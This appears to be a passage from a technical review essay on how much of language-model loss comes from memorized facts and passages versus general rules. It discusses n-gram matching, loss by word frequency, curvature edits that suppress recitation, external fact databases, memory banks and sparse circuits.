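*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) fits a single linear formula to each saved version of a model, rather than choosing a rule for each token. The formula predicts the log-probability that the model assigns to a word, using the word's overall frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The study tested 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on sentences that did not appear in the training data.

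Early in training, the formula explained 86% to 98% of the variance between words, depending on the model. That share later fell, but never below 50%, even for the largest models. The results barely changed on a separate set of words, so overfitting isn't a concern.

But variance explained doesn't measure differences in average log-probability. If a model gave every word a log-probability exactly 2 nats higher than a count-based predictor did, the counts would explain 100% of the variance but none of the 2-nat difference. The test sentences also contained no capitalized words after the first, which excludes most names and therefore many of the stored facts that might be hardest to predict from short contexts.

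The fit fell furthest for the largest Pythia models, which were also beginning to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models use more complex cues. Some of those cues could be general rules, but others could be longer n-grams, since the formula uses only the previous four words.

### Matches of any length

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on length. The method finds the longest stretch at the end of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts what came next. A table of all such stretches would be too large to store, so the method sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, and finding the first and last gives the count. The index covers 5 trillion tokens in total. Its successor, *Infini-gram mini*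 (2025), searches for exact matches at internet scale with a different structure, the FM-index.

Using 360 billion tokens from the Pile as its corpus, the method gave the correct next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens in held-out documents. A 5-gram model did so for 29%. For more than half of the tokens, the matched context had only one continuation in the corpus, and that continuation was correct 75% of the time. The median match was six tokens long.

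The method was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which usually requires a fact. For example, to predict "Warsaw" in a newly worded sentence about Marie Curie, a model has to connect the two names even if no matching phrase in the corpus does.

Liu and colleagues then mixed these predictions with those of neural models. Since the counts often give the right token a probability of zero, they used a weighted average, with the weights tuned on separate text. Converting their perplexities to nats gives the following losses on the Pile's test set, with the Pile also serving as the corpus:

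| Neural model | Loss alone | Loss with counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | 2.68 | 2.30 | 0.39 (14%) |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 2.64 | 2.38 | 0.27 (10%) |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 2.15 | 2.00 | 0.16 (7%) |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 1.87 | 1.77 | 0.11 (6%) |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 1.54 | 1.44 | 0.10 (7%) |

(Llama-2 divides text into different tokens, so its losses are not comparable with the others.)

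The GPT-Neo and GPT-J rows are the most informative because those models were also trained on the Pile. The networks had a chance to learn everything in the counts, yet adding the counts still lowers the loss. The reduction shrinks as the networks grow, which suggests that larger networks retain more of the useful phrases. The reduction is only a rough estimate of what a network failed to retain, because averaging two different predictors often helps even when neither has extra information. It also doesn't show how much of the network's own performance comes from phrases the network did retain.

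The combined model had a lower loss but did not write better. In preliminary tests, the counts sometimes produced completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then went off topic. An occasional bad token adds little to the average loss on existing text, but a model generating text has to predict the tokens that follow from a context that includes the mistake.

A more recent approach gives n-grams to the network as input. Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models*, trained a second network to produce vectors for frequent n-grams. Adding a second network with 170 million parameters to a model with 419 million lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.11 nats, twice the improvement from enlarging an ordinary model to the same total size. But when the second network had 1,020 million parameters, the combination did slightly worse than an ordinary model with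 1,099 million parameters in total.

### Is a table of counts memory or a rule?

An n-gram table generalizes in the ordinary sense. It can predict the next word of a sentence that nobody has written before, because new sentences reuse old phrases. But a general rule also has to be much shorter than a list of the cases it covers, and the table is such a list. Apart from the short rule for backing off to the longest match, the model consists almost entirely of stored counts.

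Subject-verb agreement shows how a table of word pairs differs from a rule. For 5,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs, a table of adjacent words may need 10 million entries to cover every pair. A rule needs the two word lists, with singular and plural forms marked, and an instruction to match them. It also covers pairs that never occurred in the corpus. Masking is a small step towards such a rule, because "the (any word) violinist" replaces many entries with one, but it can't restrict the gap to adjectives.

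Liu and colleagues also combined the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with counts from a larger corpus of 1.8 trillion tokens. This gave a loss of 1.49 nats, compared with 1.54 for the 70-billion-parameter model alone. At 7 bytes per token, the index of the corpus takes up 12.6 terabytes. The larger model's 57 billion extra parameters take up about 0.11 terabytes at 16 bits each, so they provide most of the same improvement with less than a hundredth of the storage.

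A network can also match the predictions of a table without storing the table. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, Nguyen's Wikipedia model could store about 5 billion bits. The corpus has 4.4 billion tokens, and each can end sequences of one to eight tokens, so the n-grams behind his rules could fill up to 35 billion rows. Even with a tenth as many distinct rows, the model would have only 1.4 bits for each. It must either keep only the rows it uses most or replace many of them with something shorter, and the 68% agreement rate is compatible with both.

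Memorizing long contexts can make a model worse at predicting from short ones. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for 10 passes, until it overfitted. Its loss on the training stories kept falling when it was given the full context. When it was given only the last few tokens, its loss eventually rose on both training and held-out stories. He suggests that the model was using its capacity to memorize long contexts at the expense of patterns that apply more widely.

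### How much of the loss falls on rare words

In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) broke down the loss by word frequency. The 2,500 most frequent words account for about 75% of the tokens in two collections of web text. In a small model trained on one of the collections, these words also accounted for nearly 75% of the loss.

Chung and Kim report the same share for larger models on a mixed set of validation texts. Multiplying each share by the model's total loss gives the contribution of each group of words, in nats per token:

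| Model | Total loss | From the 2,500 most frequent words | From all other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 4.32 | 2.07 (48%) | 2.25 (52%) |
| Pythia 1B | 2.51 | 1.76 (70%) | 0.75 (30%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.26 | 1.58 (70%) | 0.68 (30%) |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2.35 | 1.67 (71%) | 0.68 (29%) |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.12 | 1.54 (72.5%) | 0.58 (27.5%) |

The less frequent words account for a little under a third of the loss in all but the smallest model. Chung and Kim conclude that larger models improve mainly on frequent words, but the margin is modest between the two OLMo-2 models, where frequent words account for 0.13 nats of the improvement and the others for 0.10. Between the two smallest Pythia models, most of the improvement comes from the less frequent words. However, the total loss of the 160M model is surprisingly high, so the first row may not be reliable.

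"All other words" includes many that are not especially rare. In a separate test, Chung and Kim measured loss on the 10,000 least frequent words in a list of 333,333. Going from 1 to 7 billion parameters lowered the average loss on these words by only 0.06 nats in Pythia and 0.08 in OLMo-2, compared with 0.46 and 0.40 for the 2,500 most frequent words. Each of these rare words occurs only slightly more than 10,000 times in a trillion words, so together they make up about 0.01% of text. At roughly 5 nats per occurrence, they contribute about 0.0005 nats, or 0.02% of the loss of Pythia 6.9B. The improvement on less frequent words must therefore have come mostly from the many words between the 2,500 most frequent and the 10,000 least frequent.

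These bands don't measure how much of the loss comes from missing facts. "London" is a common word, but the fact that a particular minor official was born there may appear very rarely in the corpus. A model can also predict a rare surname without any memorized fact, by copying it from the previous sentence.

A model can have a high loss on rare tokens even when it has room to store the content needed to predict them. Networks normally learn a separate input vector for each token, and *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the vectors of rare tokens receive orders of magnitude less training signal than those of common ones. In *Leviathan*, Batley and Saha (2026) replaced the separate vectors with a function that shares parameters between tokens. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this reduced perplexity by 81% on tokens with a frequency below one in ten million, a drop in loss of about 1.7 nats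 per token. On tokens more frequent than one in ten thousand, perplexity fell by less than 3%. The networks were trained on the same text in the same order, so the improvement came from better sharing of what they learned rather than from more data.

Even so, the rarest tokens explain less than half of the 0.087-nat improvement in the total loss. If all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary were as common as the rarest band allows, they would make up 2% of the text, and an improvement of 1.7 nats on each would lower the average loss by 0.034 nats.

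*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) shows that weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, raises the loss on rare tokens faster than on frequent ones. The loss in each frequency band therefore depends on the training method as well as the text.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens in their contexts instead of grouping them by frequency. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to each validation token's loss:

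ℓ(s) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(s − τ))]

Here s is the training step, σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, τ is the time of the main drop, Δ is its size and λ is its steepness. The loss on most tokens had one main drop, which came at a similar time in runs with different random seeds. Many tokens dropped early and progressively fewer dropped later, and frequent tokens tended to drop first. The distribution of these times, combined with one typical shape for the drop, closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell.

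This is better evidence for stepwise learning on real text than Michaud and colleagues had, although fitting an S-shaped curve will also find a main drop when a token's loss falls in several smaller steps. Like the total loss curve, this evidence doesn't show whether the model learned a fact or a rule at each drop.

### Rare facts and the tasks that follow the counts

Measuring how often a fact appears requires counting more than words. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) identified the people, places and other entities in the training documents and in a set of trivia questions. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the one in the answer. A document that mentions both Marie Curie and Warsaw would count towards the question of where she was born, even if it says only that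 she once gave a lecture there.

Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training data, in models with up to 176 billion parameters. Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that this relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little support in the training data. That estimate extrapolates from the models and training data of 2022. More recently, Pan and colleagues also found that larger models could answer questions about rarer facts, but their models were small.

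Rare facts have different weights in question sets and in ordinary text. Suppose that half of the questions in a test concern rare facts, but only 1% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on them. If knowing a fact lowers the loss on each dependent token by 4.6 nats, a model that knows none of these facts fails half of the test, but its average loss is only 0.046 nats per token higher than if it knew them all. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in their survey of this research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that existing evaluations obscure how models behave in the tail. Average loss obscures this even more, because so few tokens depend on rare facts.

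Counts can also help distinguish between tasks. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) pairs phrases in a task's input with related phrases in its output, such as an English phrase and its translation, and counts how often the two occur together in the Pile. It then measures the correlation between these counts and the probabilities that Pythia models give to answers, and calls this correlation distributional memorization.

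Larger models did better on all four kinds of task, but only their factual question answering followed the counts more closely. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more output that did not come from the counted pairs. This fits the idea that answering factual questions depends on memorized content, while reasoning depends more on general rules.

However, the correlation is an imperfect measure of storage. It would be strong for a model that had stored only the common facts, but it would disappear once the model had stored every fact perfectly, because the model would then answer questions about common and rare facts equally well. A rising correlation may therefore mean that a model has stored only some of the facts so far, and a falling one could mean either that it has learned a rule or that it has stored nearly all the answers.

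## What is lost when stored content is removed or kept outside the weights

Corpus counts show what a model could have stored, but not what it relies on. Researchers can test this more directly by removing weights and checking which abilities get worse. Early experiments used pruning, which sets the weights that seem least important to zero. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reports that, in six models with up to 33 billion parameters, recall of facts got worse once more than about 30% of the weights were removed. In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt, persisted after 60% to 70% were removed. The models could also answer questions after heavier pruning if the prompt contained the necessary evidence.

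Large and small unpruned models differed in the same way. One would expect this if facts take up much of a model's capacity and the ability to use a prompt takes up little. But pruning removes whatever seems unimportant, whether or not it stores anything, so a more selective method would give better evidence.

### Weights that few passages use

The edit by Merullo and colleagues selects weights by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage usually has high curvature in some direction, because a small change to the weights that produce it ruins the exact wording.

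The method works on one weight matrix W at a time. For each token in a sample of about 20 million, it records the vector a that enters the matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Averaging over all tokens gives two covariance matrices:

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

An approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats the curvature of the loss with respect to W as the Kronecker product G ⊗ A. Let v_j be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and u_i those of G, with eigenvalues λ_i. The matrix is then a sum of simple components,

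W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

and the average curvature along component (i, j) is λ_i μ_j. This product is large if inputs often point along v_j and the loss is often sensitive to outputs along u_i. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and deletes the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two weight matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers.

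Memorized passages have sharp directions, but the method deletes these as flat because it averages curvature over many passages. Suppose the sample has a million passages, and only one of them depends on a particular direction. If the curvature in this direction is 1,000 on that passage and zero on all others, the average is 0.001. A direction that handles subject-verb agreement might have a curvature of only 1, but on every passage, so its average is 1. Merullo and colleagues write that the directions of individual passages largely cancel out. More precisely, they are diluted, since this kind of curvature is never negative.

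The recorded activations fit this explanation. In layer 22, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger for memorized passages than for other text, and activations along the most curved tenth were 26% stronger for other text.

But weights that hold rare rules, such as the grammar of a little-spoken language, would also look flat on average. The method therefore separates weights by how many passages use them, not by whether they hold a rule or stored content.

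### What the edit damaged

Merullo and colleagues tested recitation on passages from the training data, where the model had to reproduce 48 tokens, and on historical quotations, where it had to supply the last eight. They compared the curvature edit with two others. One uses singular value decomposition to find and delete the weakest components of the weight matrices, and requires no data. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. The last column below converts the perplexities on general text to nats.

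| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | – |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 0.18 nats |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 0.17 nats |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 0.21 nats |

The curvature edit suppressed quotations outside its tuning set, so it affected something more general than a list of target passages. But the singular value edit did about as well, so curvature doesn't seem to be essential. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's strongest components may tend to line up with high-curvature directions anyway.

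The damage to other abilities was uneven. Between logical reasoning, which survived the edit, and mathematics, which suffered most, came questions about facts. The model kept 93% to 99% of its original scores on open-book questions, where the prompt includes a source, and 74% to 86% on closed-book questions. Some individual results:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
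| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Trivia questions, with the source page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Trivia questions, without it | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| PopQA, a set of factual questions | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The two trivia rows are the most informative. The edit lowered the model's score by 13 points when it had to supply the facts from its weights but by only 4 when it could read them, so most of the damage was to stored facts or their retrieval, not to the ability to answer questions.

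The figure in the last row is well below the 66% to 74% that the model kept on the main mathematics tests. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but added the numbers incorrectly, giving 220 instead of 260. The edit had almost no effect on computer science questions from a broad knowledge test, but it cut the score on the test's mathematics questions by about a third.

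Suppressing recitation with BalancedSubnet kept accuracy much closer to the original, at 77.9% on PopQA and 61.0% on the word problems. But it left most of the quotations intact, and for many memorized prompts the model only repeated a single word.

### Why 0.18 nats is not the memorized share

The rise in loss is a poor measure of how much memorization had contributed, partly because Merullo and colleagues measured it on general text, very little of which the model recites. Suppose that one token in 1,000 belongs to a recited passage and that the edit raises the loss on each such token by 3 nats. This adds only 0.003 nats to the average. Unless recited passages are far more common than that, nearly all of the 0.18-nat rise comes from text that the model never recited.

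The edit also removed too little. It changed 3 of the 32 layers, and the model could still answer most of the closed-book questions. Even the recited passages were not entirely gone. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of the exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have erased the passages, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

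The edit also removed too much if the damaged arithmetic relied on real computation. Merullo and colleagues didn't retrain the model after the edit, so later layers received inputs unlike those in training. Some of the rise in loss is therefore probably the kind of damage that Li and Janson call spoofing. BalancedSubnet raised the loss the most but suppressed the fewest quotations, which suggests that the rise doesn't measure how much memorized content an edit removed.

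Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the labels were random, so memorizing those labels couldn't help it classify other images. The curvature edit reduced the share of these wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. But facts that a language model has memorized, such as the name of a company's chief executive, may also help it predict new text, so removing them can raise the loss there.

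### Tracing memorized passages through training

Instead of editing a finished model, Eichin and colleagues decomposed the loss on individual passages during training. They split each update of the weights into parts that come from the different training sequences in the batch, from weight decay and from the optimizer's momentum. If u_ρ is the part of the update that comes from source ρ, the change in the loss on passage x is

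Δℓ(x) = −Σ_ρ Φ(x) · u_ρ = −Σ_ρ ‖Φ(x)‖ ‖u_ρ‖ cos(Φ(x), u_ρ)

where Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Each source's effect is thus the product of three factors: how sensitive the passage is to changes in the weights, how large that part of the update is, and how well the two directions align. A positive alignment lowers the loss on the passage.

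The formula is exact, but the Pythia models' optimizer states are not available. Eichin and colleagues therefore simulated one update at each saved checkpoint, without momentum and with the passage they were studying added to the batch.

Memorized passages differed from others mainly in how well each passage aligned with the update it produced. For most of training, this alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for rarer memorized passages, and about 0.18 for passages that the 1-billion-parameter model did not memorize. The often-repeated passages had negative alignment with the updates from other text, mainly in the lowest layers. This is the basis for the paper's explanation that such passages need repetition to stay memorized.

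The loss on the often-repeated passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages after 256 steps. The loss on the rarer passages diverged after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, a simple classifier could predict which passages the final model would memorize, with 84% accuracy from the loss alone and 91% if it also used the factors in the decomposition. The classifier was trained on only 128 passages.

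Eichin and colleagues then used the decomposition to choose which parameters to remove. They ranked the parameters by how much each had contributed when training on a passage lowered the loss on that same passage, and set the top ones to zero in the final model. With rankings from step 2,000, zeroing at most one parameter in 5,000 stopped nearly all recitation. With rankings from later checkpoints, at most one in 50,000 was enough, and the loss on the comparison passages changed by less than 0.1. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could also stop the recitation.

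Breaking so few parameters is enough to stop a model from reciting the passages, but this doesn't show how many parameters store them. A single attention head is unlikely to contain every passage in the sample. It more likely does something required to recite any of them, such as carrying information from earlier tokens, so the content could remain in the weights after the model can no longer retrieve it. The researchers also chose the parameters and tested the result using the same passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether reciting other memorized passages depends on those parameters.

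The test for recitation does not always give the same result. Eichin and colleagues took their passages from an existing list of sequences that Pythia models can reproduce, but in their own test the models failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of them. In most of these failures only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

### Passages that a model can guess

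A passage may also pass the test without being stored. In 2024, Prashanth and colleagues divided the passages that Pythia models reproduce into three classes. Recited passages have more than five copies in the training data. Reconstructed passages have five or fewer but follow a repeating or counting pattern. Recollected passages are the rest, which the model seems to have memorized from only a few copies.

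*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2026) tested whether these classes correspond to different mechanisms. Attention weights show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and for a 64-token passage they form a square grid that can be treated as an image. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's class from these grids, assuming that classes with different mechanisms should be easy to tell apart. They compared 54 ways of dividing the passages into classes, using Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters.

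The networks did poorly at sorting passages into the classes of Prashanth and colleagues plus a class for passages that the model had not memorized. Their F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) on the hardest class was 64.7%. The best division split reproduced passages into only two classes. Guessed passages follow a pattern or have a continuation that overlaps by at least half with the prompt, and recalled passages are all the others. With this division, the lowest F1 score was 89.0%. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, but after correcting for this, the scores are still 53% and 84%.

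One guessed passage is a list of software file paths in which each line is nearly the same as the one before, so a model can continue the list without having stored it. Dentan and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of reproducible passages are guessed, but they don't give a percentage, and their test sets contained equal numbers from each class.

Dentan and colleagues also argue that memorization from a few copies may be an illusion, since the recollected passages did not form a distinct class. Eichin and colleagues did find differences between rare and often-repeated passages. The results may be compatible. Eichin and colleagues had removed program code and repetitive text, which probably excluded many guessed passages, and they measured how passages interact during training, while Dentan and colleagues looked at attention in the finished model. Two passages could need different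 amounts of repetition and still produce the same attention pattern once the model has stored them.

The comparison somewhat favours the guess class, because overlap between a prompt and its continuation appears in attention weights as diagonal lines. Differences that exist only in the MLP layers, where much of a model's factual content may be, would not appear there. Still, some reproduced passages are clearly guessable. The training passages that Merullo and colleagues used include a sequence of numbers that rise by ten, which the model still continued correctly for several numbers after the curvature edit. Counting such cases as recitation overstates both how much text the model had memorized and how much of it survives an edit.

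### Memorized answers that depend on a general rule

The overlapping circuits in *Reason to Rote* suggest that even a passage a model has clearly stored may depend on general computation. The paper studied small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks, with 5% of the training answers deliberately wrong. One task was adding two four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which a model can answer by first identifying the mentor.

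The addition model first learned to add. It gave correct sums even for problems whose training answers were wrong, although it had never seen those sums. It switched to the wrong answers only later in training.

After the switch, the model still computed the correct sums internally. When the researchers converted the activations after an intermediate layer into predictions, the most likely first digit was the correct one for about half of the memorized problems and the memorized one for about 10%. In the last layer, the memorized digit was the most likely almost every time. In the other task, removing information about the mentor from the activations made the model worse at producing its memorized answers, even though it could in principle look these up without knowing the mentor.

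In the addition model, memorization consisted of small changes to neurons that already helped with addition. One example in the training data gives 3536 + 4028 as 6108, when the correct sum is 7564. After the model memorized this wrong answer, the activation on this problem of a neuron that normally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000 fell from 2.07 to 0.18. The neuron's response to most other problems changed little.

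The model needs some of its machinery for addition to produce memorized answers, but addition depends little on those answers. When the researchers replaced the activations of the later MLP layers with those from before memorization, most of the memorized answers disappeared, while accuracy on new problems was 100%. This asymmetry makes the result easier to reconcile with the curvature edit, which suppressed recitation while leaving logical reasoning intact. Because removing the general rule would also remove memorized answers, an experiment that did so would include their contribution in its estimate of the rule's.

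A wrong sum contradicts a rule the model has learned, so the model can store it as an exception. An ordinary fact, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, may work differently, because no rule gives a default answer for the model to override.

### Facts in a database

Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) gave small language models a database of facts to consult. They built it by having a separate model mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. Each fact has the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Marie Curie, birthplace) → Warsaw, and the database contains 54.6 million of them.

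The training text contained a lookup request and its result before each marked fact. The researchers excluded the results from the training loss, so training did not directly reward the model for memorizing them. The model learned when to look up a fact, how to phrase the request and how to continue the text after receiving the result.

On new Wikipedia text, the models with a database had perplexity 1.98 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. The size of this difference in nats depends on the starting perplexity. A fall from 20 to 18.02 is 0.10 nats, while a fall from 10 to 8.02 is 0.22. The models with a database also did better on a stricter measure that included a penalty for writing the lookup requests.

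Neither measure counts the information in the facts that the database returns, so the improvement partly reflects information that has moved out of the model. If a fact takes 30 bits, as in the earlier examples, the database contains 1.6 billion bits. The largest of these models has 382 million parameters and could store only about 1.4 billion bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

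Zhao and colleagues also switched the database off. They tested the models on writing biographies, where the score is the percentage of claims that a reference source supports, and on completing factual statements:

| Model | Supported claims in biographies | Statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Same size, with the database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
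| Same model, with the database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With the database, the small model performed nearly as well as one with 18 times as many parameters, although the larger model was not trained only on Wikipedia. Without the database, the small model still completed 38.5% of the statements. Some of these answers are probably educated guesses, and others may be facts the annotation missed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

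The 13.5-point gap between the first and third rows roughly indicates how much stored facts contribute to the ordinary model's completions. It may overstate this contribution, since a model that has learned to rely on lookups is at a disadvantage without them. On biographies, the gap is only 1.2 points. The ordinary model seems to have stored so few facts about these people that most of its supported claims could be safe guesses.

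On five tests of general language understanding, the models with a database did about as well as ordinary models. Deleting facts also did much less harm to other abilities than the curvature edit did. In a test on invented authors, removing their entries from the database was enough to make the model forget them, and its other abilities did not decline.

### Facts in a separate bank of weights

A database works best for facts that fit into its format. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) used training to determine what to store outside the main model. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and continued this way to four levels. Each group can have its own block of extra MLP weights, and the model loads only the blocks for the groups a given document belongs to.

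A block receives updates only from documents on similar topics, while the main model receives them from all text. Text on other topics is therefore less likely to overwrite what a block has stored. Eichin and colleagues observed this kind of forgetting for repeated passages.

For comparison, the researchers trained a generic block of the same size that the model can load for any document. The table gives the results on Wikipedia:

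| Main model | Whole bank | Weights loaded | Perplexity with the generic block | Perplexity with matching blocks | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 4.6 billion | 18 million | 16.7 | 14.2 | 0.16 nats (5.8%) |
| 410 million | 12.7 billion | 50 million | 13.8 | 12.4 | 0.11 nats (4.1%) |
| 1.4 billion | 21.1 billion | 153 million | 11.0 | 10.2 | 0.08 nats (3.1%) |

The choice of blocks depended on the whole article, including words the model had not yet predicted. This gives the matching blocks an advantage of at most 0.014 nats per token. The banks in the table use three levels, which gives 4,096 possible combinations, so the choice conveys at most 12 bits, or 8.3 nats, and the average article has about 615 tokens.

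The bank is an inefficient way to reduce the loss in terms of total storage. An ordinary model with 410 million parameters had a perplexity of 13.9, slightly lower than that of the smallest model with its 4.6-billion-parameter bank. The bank's advantage is that most of it can stay on a disk.

The division between the main model and the bank also depends on how they are trained. When Pouransari and colleagues froze the 160-million-parameter model and trained only the bank, matching blocks reduced the loss by 0.09 nats, compared with 0.16 nats when they trained both together, which let the main model adapt to the blocks.

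Again, these averages don't show the large changes in the models' factual recall. With matching blocks, the largest model's score on tests of common knowledge barely changed (64.4% to 64.5%), but its score on tests of more specific knowledge rose from 51.3% to 54.9%. For the chemical elements mentioned least often in the training data, a model with the bank gave the correct atomic number 83% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary model of the same size. The relevant content was fairly concentrated, since blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the 410-million-parameter model's bank reduced its accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%.

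The reductions in the table measure how much extra storage helps a model that already stores many facts, not the contribution of all stored facts. They also don't come only from facts, since a block for articles about chemistry can also learn the vocabulary and usual structure of such articles. The reductions shrink as the main model grows, possibly because larger models have already stored more of what the bank offers. But the bank also shrinks relative to the main model, from 29 times its size to 15 times, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

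## How much of the loss returns when a model is rebuilt from identified parts

Removing stored content shows which abilities depend on it. Researchers can also keep only the parts of a model that they have identified and measure how well those parts predict text. If a few readable parts recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy, that would be strong evidence that the model works mostly by general rules.

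### Circuits for single behaviours

Early work of this kind linked individual attention heads to particular effects. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the fall in loss between early and late positions in a text. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of a token if it has already appeared and earlier layers are predicting it again. They attributed 76.9% of the head's effect to this behaviour, called copy suppression. That figure describes only one of the model's 144 heads.

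In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, to make the models' circuits easier to isolate. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The target was usually 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

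At any given task loss, these circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than the circuits in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to opening quotation marks. The first responds to any opening mark, and the second's output is positive or negative depending on the type of mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

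The circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. A longer list dilutes this average, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit therefore follows a general rule, but one that can fail on long nested lists.

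We can infer little about the model's total loss from these results. Suppose one token in 100 closes a string, and a circuit lowers the loss on the choice of quotation mark from 0.69 nats, the loss from a coin toss, to 0.15. The circuit then lowers the average loss by 0.005 nats per token. Predicting most tokens isn't a choice between two clear candidates, and nobody has a list of tasks that covers them all. A part may also do something different on other inputs, which is why *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests individual weights on the full training distribution instead of on chosen tasks.

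Sparse weights also shorten the description less than the ratio of one in 1,000 suggests. The description has to include each nonzero weight's position as well as its value, and the position takes about 11 bits at that density. The model also needs a much larger grid of possible connections to reach the same loss. Gao and colleagues found that greater sparsity makes predictions worse if the grid stays the same size. They call such models extremely inefficient to train, and had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

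### Circuits that the search creates

A circuit can reach the target loss by a method that the full model doesn't use. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on three simple tasks in English. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the ordinary model on two of the tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on the third.

Drori then changed a task in which the model has to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. In the new version, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a pattern that makes no sense in English and that the model had no reason to learn. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes, or individual units, that was right more than 95% of the time, while the original task needed about 10. The search can therefore assemble a new behaviour from parts that serve other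 purposes.

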